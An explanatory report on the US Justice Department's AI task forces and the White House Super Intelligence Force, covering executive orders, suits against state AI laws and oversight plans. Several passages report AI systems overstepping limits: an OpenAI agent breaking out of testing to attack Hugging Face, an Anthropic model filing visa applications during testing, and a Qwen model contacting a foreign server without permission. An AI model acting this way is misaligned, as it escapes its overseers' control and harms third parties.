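# The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force and its link to the White House Super Intelligence Force

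## The Justice Department and its first AI task force, January to September 2026

The United States Department of Justice created the Super Intelligence Task Force (the Justice task force) on 5 November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving artificial intelligence (AI). According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), it is also the department's "main link" to the Super Intelligence Force (the White House Force), the interagency body that President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. The names are nearly the same because, five days before that announcement, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

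Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, confused the Justice Department's task force with the White House Force. Giella wrote that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force that issued the Justice Department's guidance on AI compliance, but Clayton chairs the White House Force. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss lead the Justice Department's task force, and both work under Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to *Aux États-Unis, le vocabulaire de l'IA devient une affaire politique* (2026), an article on the French technology site Begeek.

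The department already had an AI task force with a much smaller job. Since January 2026, the AI Litigation Task Force's only responsibility had been to challenge state AI laws in court. It had its own limited link to the White House.

### Who does what in the Justice Department

The Attorney General heads the department and sits in the President's Cabinet. Pam Bondi held the post in January 2026, and Blanche held it by November. The Deputy Attorney General ranks second and supervises the whole department day to day. The Associate Attorney General ranks third and oversees most of the divisions that bring and defend civil suits. Woodward had that job by June 2026, when *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) quoted him as the department's No. 3. Each of these officials has an office of lawyers and advisers, who take part when an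 Attorney General lists, for example, "the Office of the Associate Attorney General" as a member of a group.

Most of the department's work happens in its divisions, agencies and offices, which it calls components. These include the Criminal, Civil, Civil Rights and National Security Divisions, the FBI, and many smaller offices. The Solicitor General's office handles the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The President appoints 93 US attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices across the country. They bring most federal criminal cases and a large share of the civil ones.

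In a criminal case, the government accuses someone of a crime that Congress has defined, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. In a civil case, it sues for money or a court order and usually has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. The same facts can lead to both. A contractor that lied to a federal agency about what its AI product could do might face a wire fraud prosecution and also a civil suit to recover the money. Different lawyers in different components would run the two cases, which is the ordinary reason for wanting someone to coordinate them.

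The department can also bring a civil suit against a state, arguing that one of the state's laws is unconstitutional and asking the court to stop the state from enforcing it. The AI Litigation Task Force existed to bring suits of this kind.

An Attorney General can set up a departmental task force with a short memorandum and staff it from existing offices. Jeff Sessions did so in February 2018 with the Justice Department's *Cyber-Digital Task Force* (2018). PubKGroup, a publisher of legal news, listed the offices that were to send representatives, including the Criminal and National Security Divisions, the US attorneys, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The Deputy Attorney General was to appoint a senior official as chair. Sessions asked the task force to survey the department's work on cyber threats and work out how to improve it.

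A memorandum of this sort can change which cases get attention and whose agreement a lawyer needs before filing one. It cannot add to the department's legal powers. Only Congress can create a federal crime, and a prosecutor who joins a task force gains no new authority.

### Why the administration says "super intelligence"

Trump had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to suggest other names for AI (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). On 22 September 2026 he announced his choice, "super intelligence". Official documents would use that term for AI (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, the same day as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the change.

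According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), the order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. Trump gave the new term the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A bank's credit-scoring model and a spam filter both fit that definition. Federal agencies that have written "super intelligence" since September have therefore meant AI of any strength.

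The borrowed definition was supposed to be temporary. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. On 6 December, Giella still defined the term in the order's own words. Wiley Rein's lawyers concluded that, until Congress amends the statutes, the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. This is important for Justice Department lawyers because an indictment or a complaint has to rest on existing law, whatever the department calls the technology in its press releases.

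Researchers and AI companies use "superintelligence", normally written as one word, in a much more specific sense, to mean a hypothetical machine that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field. Giella quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had this meaning in mind when he doubted that humanity could keep control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the conflict between the two meanings on 23 September, before Trump had signed anything.

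In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Researchers use that word for a machine far beyond human ability, but Executive Order 14434 uses the term so broadly that a ban based on its definition would also outlaw spam filters.

Trump explained the change by saying that "artificial" makes the technology sound like a hoax, and the order adds that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old term. According to Lawler, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that public hostility to AI and data centres will hold the industry back, and the new label evokes the technology's promise without the old one's bad associations. Consistent with this account, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had begun to call data centres, which many communities are fighting, "super intelligence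 factories". In a YouGov poll that Lawler cited, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

Many news organisations declined to switch because they found the change needless and confusing, Begeek reported. Trump, annoyed that *The Wall Street Journal* had not adopted his preference at once, said he wanted to ban the old term, and he later described people who still use it as "the enemy". Some AI companies told Lawler that they would say "SI" when dealing with the government, while others doubted that the term would spread further. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly obeyed Trump, but inconsistently. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names, Giella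 found.

### Executive Order 14365

The AI Litigation Task Force has "AI" in its name because it predates the newer "Super Intelligence" wording. It goes back to Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Trump complained in the order that the states were regulating AI too much. He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some try to govern conduct beyond their borders. He singled out a Colorado statute against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results. The order's stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

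Only Congress can enact such a framework, and Trump asked his advisers to draft a proposal for one. In the meantime he gave several agencies something to do about the state laws already on the books:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a review that identified "onerous" state laws and those that should go to the task force.
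- The Commerce Department was also to make states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices already does so.

The draft legislation was to exempt some state laws from pre-emption, including otherwise lawful ones on child safety and on the states' own use of AI. Trump did not include these exemptions in the task force's mandate, so its lawyers could in principle challenge state laws that the administration was not asking Congress to pre-empt.

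An executive order cannot strike down a state law. The department uses the policy in Executive Order 14365 to choose which state laws to challenge, and then has to persuade a judge that each law is invalid for a reason independent of that policy. Trump suggested two such reasons and left room for others.

One ground for a challenge is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. This argument is harder to win than the order suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sold in the state, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. A developer who objects that Colorado's rules affect what it does at its offices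 in California would have to show why that decision doesn't defeat its claim.

The other is pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Trump wrote in the order that "existing Federal regulations" might pre-empt state AI laws, but he conceded that no national standard yet existed, so there was little federal law to override them. The assignments to the two commissions look like an attempt to supply that law.

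There is also a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The argument that the department made in its first case fell under this category.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January, a day before the deadline, Bondi announced the group to all Justice Department employees in a memorandum of about a page, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported the announcement the same day and noted opposition to Trump's order in both parties.

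Most of the memorandum is quoted from the order. The group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the President's policy, on the grounds he had suggested. Bondi added the details of its membership. She or her designee would chair the group, with the Associate Attorney General as vice chair. The other members would come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, from the Civil Division, and from any other component she chose to add.

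The task force's one job was to sue states. Including the Solicitor General's office made sense because a dispute over whether a state may regulate AI could well reach the Supreme Court. Bondi did not name the Criminal Division, the FBI or the US attorneys, and the task force did not need them for this job.

The memorandum's last paragraph holds the link to the White House. Bondi repeated Trump's instruction that the group "shall consult from time to time" with four of his aides:

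- his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency;
- his science and technology adviser;
- his economic policy adviser;
- the White House Counsel, who is the chief lawyer there.

In January, the clause required the department to consult four of the President's advisers only about "the emergence of specific State AI laws that warrant challenge". The advisers could say which state laws they objected to, but they had no vote on what the department filed. The clause did not cover prosecutions, suits against companies or federal AI policy in general. It required consultation "from time to time", with no set schedule, and the four advisers did not form a body with a chair or staff. In November, the department made the Justice task force its main channel to a standing White House body for AI matters generally.

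The same four advisers could also influence the task force through the Commerce Department's review of state laws, which was supposed to supply it with targets. Trump had told the Commerce Secretary to consult them in preparing the review, so they could influence which laws reached the Justice Department as well as what it did with them. On paper, at least, their role in the review was probably the more powerful one, because choosing the candidate laws settled a good deal before the lawyers began.

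### The suits

The first case concerned the Colorado law that Trump had singled out, Senate Bill 24-205. The state adopted it in May 2024, and it was to take effect on 30 June 2026. It imposes disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that develop or use AI systems that help decide matters such as mortgage applications, student admissions and hiring. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court in Colorado to block the law before it took effect, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

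On 24 April the Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit, becoming a party to it and filing its own complaint. PPC Land (2026) reported that the department asked the court to declare the law invalid and forbid its enforcement, and that no federal administration had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law before. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, called the intervention the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News.

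The department based its complaint on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race, sex and similar traits. It relied on neither of the grounds Trump had spelled out. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues describe the department's two claims in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The first is that Colorado compels developers to discriminate, because a company that must prevent its system from producing unequal results for different groups will have to adjust the system with those groups in mind. The second is that Colorado permits discrimination, because the law exempts algorithms designed to increase diversity or, in the words the department quoted in its press release, "redress historic discrimination".

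The claim about compulsion is more ambitious because it challenges the law's main purpose. Colorado's legislators meant to protect students and job applicants from biased software, and a company can often remove a bias without sorting anybody by race, for instance by dropping a data field that predicts nothing useful. The exemption is easier to challenge, but a court that accepted only that part of the argument might strike out the exemption and leave the companies' duties in place, which would not help xAI much.

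It seems more likely than not that the AI Litigation Task Force was involved in this suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the suit was the group's work. But this is exactly the kind of suit Trump created the group to bring, and it challenges the only law he had named. The press release also quotes the head of the Civil Division, which had a seat on the task force. However, Bondi had not put Dhillon's Civil Rights Division on her list of members, though she had reserved the right to add to it.

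By late April, Colorado had not yet responded in court. A spokesman for its attorney general, Phil Weiser, told the Miami Herald (2026) only that the office would "do our talking in our court papers". State legislators expected a bill to change the law within days. The law firm Proskauer saw xAI's suit as a sign of growing concern that such efforts would come too late, and advised employers to prepare as if the June date would hold. Cooper and colleagues thought the department's move could encourage challenges to other states' AI laws.

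In August the department took xAI's side against a second state. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification", which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and xAI had sued. The department filed a statement of interest, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. A statement of interest is a milder step than the one the department took in Colorado, because it gives the court the government's views without making the government a party. The filing fits the AI Litigation Task Force's mandate, but Raw Story did not link it to the group.

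A filing in June fell outside the mandate because it sought to protect an AI company from a suit that involved no state AI law. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi. The department asked to intervene and have the suit dismissed, arguing that the data centre was "critical to the economy" and to the military. Woodward, who was both Associate Attorney General and vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force, publicly defended the move. Daly and Condon pointed out that all three filings helped xAI, whose owner had given more to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor.

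That same month, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the federal laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. These prosecutions lay outside the mandate of the AI Litigation Task Force, which could only challenge state laws.

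## The White House Super Intelligence Force, September to December 2026

The instruction to prosecutors was one short section of the June order. Trump used most of the rest to strengthen the defences of government computers and to give federal agencies early access to the most capable AI models. That access was still voluntary in September, when AI company chiefs signed a pledge at the White House. Days later, Trump announced a body to coordinate the government's role.

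### The June order on access to new models

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out a scheme with AI developers. The scheme starts with classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. If the model does well enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Early access lets a partner such as a bank or power company find holes in its own systems before criminals do. The government's period of up to 30 days ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

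In the order's published text, Trump ruled out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can release a model without showing it to the government and not break any rule in the order. The leading companies have taken part anyway. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through the reviews by early October. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which is slightly odd because Trump had put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the scheme and told them only to consult Commerce.

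Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the order and a national security memorandum of 6 June as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which AI companies had a relatively free hand. That seems right about the direction of policy, but Trump's order limits the government to seeing what the companies choose to show it, which leaves it in a weak position to oversee them.

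The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software weaknesses, check them and get them patched in a sensible sequence. According to Verdict, the resulting group is called "Gold Eagle". It brings together the White House, the Treasury, the Department of War, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and private companies.

### The September accord

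The danger that the June order was meant to address became harder to dismiss over the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September Trump promised to set up an AI task force, but the companies made their own pledge first.

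On 29 September, the day he signed the order on the term "super intelligence", Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. They signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary agreement with four layers of safety controls for advanced AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding" and a "constitution". The signatories endorsed independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's site.

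Six companies signed, according to Trump and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The American Bazaar names SpaceX's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories. Emergent omits SpaceX but adds Alphabet, Google's parent company, which brings the combined total to six. Neither list includes Microsoft, Amazon or the chipmaker AMD, although AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, appears in a photograph of the lunch in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

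"Morally binding" means that nobody can sue or fine a company just for breaking the accord. Scott Kupor, who now helps lead the White House Force, still thinks companies will feel real pressure. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight. Presumably, a board that has read a damaging audit can't tell investors that all is well without risking a fraud case.

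This could work for some failures, but it depends on the companies commissioning honest audits. Securities law also protects people who buy shares, so this approach would do little for a hospital whose records an escaped agent has wiped.

### The announcement of 4 October

On 3 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the new group would have 120 days to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relays this account from the news agency AFP. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social the next day, Sunday 4 October, and presented it as the sequel to the accord. He wrote that it would coordinate federal agencies' work on AI so that the country stays ahead of the rest of the world and Americans' interests are safe. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious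 organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

Trump put four officials in charge:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies and chairs the Force;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition;
- Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
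- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which is roughly the federal government's human resources department.

The four report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them leads a Justice Department office, though Clayton did until recently. He was the US attorney in Manhattan in 2025 and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, and he still talks about the problem as a financial regulator would.

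Attorney General Todd Blanche is probably not a member of the White House force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the Vice President, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", as members besides the leaders. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) confirms two of them, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These lists give prominent names and may not be complete, but the Attorney General is as prominent as most of the people on them, and a reporter who knew he was a member would be unlikely to have left him out.

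If Blanche has no seat on the Force, the Justice Department needs another way to deal with it. The department's own task force, created a month later, provides one.

The members disagree about what the government should do. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models, Curi reported. Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Clayton is supposed to hold the group together, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. Kupor played down the differences. "There's nothing that's not political in this town," he told Curi, adding that everyone agreed with the President on the need to win. On legislation, he argued that fixed rules for such a fast-changing technology could become obsolete immediately.

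### Legal form and charter

Trump announced the Force in a social media post but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. There seems to be no statute or published executive order behind it. It is best understood as an interagency task force, a group of officials the President has asked to work together and advise him. He needs no law to form one, but, like a task force inside the Justice Department, it adds nothing to its members' legal powers.

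The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) broke the news in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, based on an announcement the White House had shared with her outlet, Semafor. The White House does not appear to have published the charter. Federal law requires many advisory committees to file their charters publicly but exempts those made up entirely of federal employees. The Force may well qualify for that exemption, though Sacks's membership would put this in doubt if he no longer holds a government job.

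Without the charter's text, outsiders can't check whether it lists the members, whether the members vote, or whether other agencies have promised to act on the Force's requests. The text might also settle the question of the Attorney General's seat.

### The first meeting

Gold reported that the Force's 120-day term began when its charter was adopted, so it ends on about 12 February 2027. (Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February.) By then the members are due to tell the President what risks and opportunities they see in AI and what part of the problem belongs to the federal government. Kupor told Curi that they might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, but that it was too early to say. He did not want to produce a "Ph.D. dissertation". He planned to start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, and he expected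 Clayton to watch the intelligence agencies closely.

The members assigned three tasks, which Stan (2026) described the next day in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the White House accord. According to Daws, Clayton may let industry leaders go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American finance has long had such bodies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them, under SEC supervision. Clayton knows this system well, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected oversight of AI to develop through discussion, as risk models in finance did with the help of the SEC and the Federal Reserve.

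Stockbrokers obey their self-regulator because federal law in effect makes membership a condition of doing business with the public, but unless Congress changed the law, an AI developer could leave a standards body whenever its standards became inconvenient. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust will also require government involvement. According to Daws, his priorities for the Force include talks with China and the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A pledge by six American companies seems unlikely to deal with either.

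Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. He is one of the officials most wary of regulation, and this is the part of the programme that most resembles it. His role may reassure the companies, but it may also mean that they are required to do little. The test will be whether a company has to report an incident that nobody outside it has noticed.

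The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
- "model control and accountability", which presumably includes how developers keep a model from acting against instructions and who answers for it when they fail.

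The last of these is closest to the Justice Department's work, because prosecutors and civil lawyers have to decide who is responsible when an AI agent does something illegal.

The members did not discuss any new laws or rules. Stan noted that this comes from a White House account reported by Bloomberg, so it is the administration's own description of a closed meeting. It fits what Kupor had said about legislation. The Force could still recommend new laws or rules, since Clayton had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the group would review existing law and explore what Congress might do.

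### The visa applications and the warning to companies

The Force's first case concerned a model that had submitted visa applications. The model had applied to a government while Anthropic, its developer, still considered it to be in testing.

The four leaders then told every AI company, in the same week as the first meeting, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The wording suggests that they thought Anthropic had been slow to tell the government, or perhaps that they had lost patience with the summer's late disclosures.

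The leaders did not name a penalty, and the Force had no rule against reporting late because the reporting system assigned to Michael was not yet in place. Companies still had reasons to take the warning seriously. Each of the four leaders runs an agency or a large office, and an AI company that wants federal contracts or a smooth review of its next model would want to stay on good terms with them. But this pressure is informal, and companies could not tell from the warning how quickly they had to report.

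The Justice Department did not yet have a task force of its own to which anyone could have referred the case.

### November and early December

The Force met again on Thursday 12 November. Constantin, citing a Reuters story based on an administration statement, reported that Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents and share information about cyber threats. The members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report weaknesses and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) names banking, energy and emergency services as the sectors they meant.

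Operators have reason to fear reporting incidents. A bank that reports that an AI agent got into its customers' accounts, for example, may give its regulator the evidence for a fine. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this problem by protecting companies that monitor their networks and share what they find with each other and the government. The act was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it.

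Emergent went further than Reuters, reporting that the Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. The reason it gave was that existing enforcement standards might be out of date and discourage companies from coming forward. Emergent called this a reversal of the October warning.

Some advice of this kind probably exists. Newsroom America noted on 23 November that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had covered the Force's "recommendations on cyberattack liability". The details are less certain. Emergent dates the meeting to 14 November, two days after it took place, and says the Force signed the September accord, which predates the Force.

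Reports differ on who would get the relief. Emergent reports that it is for AI companies that disclose incidents voluntarily, whereas Constantin and EconoTimes describe protection for banks, energy firms and emergency services that come under attack. If it covers only victims, there was no reversal, because the leaders had aimed their October warning at developers. If it also covers developers, the Force has softened its position, though the two messages can still be consistent, because companies would have to report quickly and would face lighter consequences if they did.

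The Force can only advise. An agency that takes the advice can hold back its own fines, but it can't stop customers from suing. The advice also didn't settle what prosecutors would do. The Justice Department's task force had been formed one week before the meeting.

Emergent's list of those present includes the four leaders, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. Blanche is not on the list, which is slight further evidence that he has no seat. Kratsios holds one of the four posts that the AI Litigation Task Force has had to consult since January, so at least one White House adviser is now connected to both groups. The officials also discussed testing models before release. Emergent reports that the NSA and a standards centre in the Commerce Department do this testing under the June order. Clayton suggested that more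 companies might join the accord.

Five days after the meeting, senators asked the Force to do a good deal more. In a letter to Clayton dated 17 November, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they urged a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats. They gave four reasons for the urgency:

- AI had uncovered serious, decades-old weaknesses in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies had taken sites offline to fix them.
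- Large US banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them.
- Japan had suffered a run of cyberattacks and large data leaks.
- Researchers at the AI company Cohere had reported that a Chinese model, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China without permission during a test. The senators accepted that this did not prove deliberate malice.

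The senators wanted the Force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, and to speed up the use of AI tools that find weaknesses, write and test fixes, and block attacks. Gold Eagle already exists to do some of this. Their main complaint was that AI can find a weakness faster than most organisations can patch it, because testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. Another meeting of agencies and companies would help only if it led to money or staff for the hospitals and small utilities that are furthest behind, and the Force has no known budget for either.

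The senators addressed their letter to Clayton but called his group the "Super Intelligence Task Force", by then the name of the Justice Department's group. On 5 December, the White House Force was 51 days into its 120-day period.

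## The order of 5 November 2026 and the role of main link

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, three weeks after the White House Force adopted its charter. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an automated story on a local news site in Ohio, repeats much of the press release, including statements by Attorney General Todd Blanche and the task force's two leaders. GeekWeek's *USA chcą kontrolować superinteligencję. Jednostka do walki z przestępczością*, an article on a Polish technology site, gives the fullest list of the task force's functions.

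Blanche probably signed a memorandum as well, since the department usually sets up such groups that way. Its *Select Publications*, a list of official documents, includes the papers that created the Joint Task Force October 7 in February 2025, the Second Amendment Enforcement Task Force that April and the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. A memorandum would also explain how GeekWeek got details that a press release would normally leave out, such as what happens to the January group's records.

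GeekWeek paraphrased the department in another language, so its article is better evidence of the task force's subject matter than of its power. A translator can easily blur the difference between "coordinates" and "supervises", which matters because a prosecutor can ignore someone who coordinates but not someone who supervises.

### Leaders and members

Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, and Stephen Weiss, an Associate Deputy Attorney General, lead the Justice task force. Their titles are similar, but Weiss is a senior lawyer on the staff of the Deputy Attorney General, who ranks directly above Woodward. In a press release of 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Weiss "co-chairs" the group, so he and Woodward are presumably equals there despite their difference in rank.

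The pairing makes sense for a group that has to cover both criminal and civil enforcement. Woodward can direct the Civil Division, but the Criminal Division, the FBI and the US attorneys answer to the Deputy Attorney General. Weiss can take a problem with any of them directly to the Deputy's office. He can't overrule a US attorney, so his influence depends on how much the Deputy supports him.

Woodward was vice chair of the AI Litigation Task Force, which Pam Bondi or her designee was to chair. He has moved up in the new group, and the Attorney General has no formal place at its head. The two officials leading it will probably settle day-to-day disputes between prosecutors better than an Attorney General would, because they have time for it, though the change appears to give AI slightly lower formal standing in the department.

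J News Network and GeekWeek name the leaders but no member components. The best clue to the membership is the list of offenders in the press release, because different parts of the department normally pursue each kind:

- Foreign states and the hackers they sponsor are mostly a matter for the National Security Division and the FBI.
- Transnational criminal organisations fall to the Criminal Division, the US attorneys and investigators from several agencies.
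- For people and companies that commit fraud or break the law in other ways, the department has a new fraud division as well as the US attorneys and the Civil Division.

A task force that lacked any of these would struggle to do its job. The offices on Bondi's January list, including the Solicitor General's, are probably still represented too, since the new group took over the old one's staff. The list headed "Components" in the December press release can't be a list of members, because it contains only the offices of the Attorney General and the Associate Attorney General and omits the office where Weiss works.

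### Coordinating and supervising cases

The task force will coordinate prosecutors and investigators across the country, according to GeekWeek. Suppose a gang clones grandchildren's voices to call pensioners in eight states and beg for bail money. Eight US attorneys' offices could each open a file on a few thousand dollars of losses, and none would think the case worth much effort. A group that saw all eight files could pick one office to lead and have the others send it their evidence.

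Coordination can be much stricter than this. A 2022 policy, for example, requires federal prosecutors to consult the Criminal Division's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the main federal hacking law. A similar rule for AI cases would give Woodward and Weiss a say in prosecutions nationwide, but neither J News Network nor GeekWeek reports one.

Such a rule would be hard to write. The administration's definition of super intelligence covers even spam filters, and many fraudsters now use chatbots to write their emails. If every such case had to go through the task force, it would be overwhelmed. The rule would need a threshold, perhaps based on the size of the loss or whether AI was essential to the crime.

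Dille wrote that the group would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. GeekWeek reported that it would also conduct and supervise criminal proceedings and enforce civil law against people who misuse the technology. Conducting cases requires trial lawyers and a budget for experts, whereas a few officials can coordinate them.

The most likely arrangement is that the components bring most of the cases and the task force monitors the important ones. The main exceptions are the challenges to state AI laws that the task force inherited from the January group, which existed only to litigate.

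When criminal and civil lawyers in one group investigate the same company, they can agree on who goes first and avoid undermining each other. But they can't freely share evidence. Prosecutors gather much of theirs through grand juries, which work in secret, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983) that the department's civil lawyers generally need a court order to see it. The civil lawyers in an AI case may therefore have to wait, or collect the same documents again by other means.

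### Guidance and advice on regulation

GeekWeek lists two related jobs: preparing guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI, and assessing whether companies have adequate safeguards against misuse. Weiss had hinted at the second in the November press release, where he called for companies to exercise "vigorous internal controls".

The first guidance followed on 3 December. It tells prosecutors how to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to the press release's headline, the task force issued the guidance, but in the text the department announces it "in coordination with" the task force. This suggests that Woodward and Weiss's task force helps draft the guidance and the department adopts it, as one would expect when the task force has no legal powers of its own.

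"Assessing safeguards" almost certainly means that prosecutors look at a company's safeguards only once they are already investigating it, not that officials inspect AI companies in general. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department ruled out acting as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment.

The department will also advise on future regulation, with the aim of helping American technology develop and sparing companies excessive restrictions. This role is not entirely new, because Justice Department lawyers have long commented on bills and checked the legality of executive orders. The task force could add experience from cases. For example, it could tell Congress if prosecutors find that they can't charge anyone when an AI agent empties a bank account without the agent's owner intending it.

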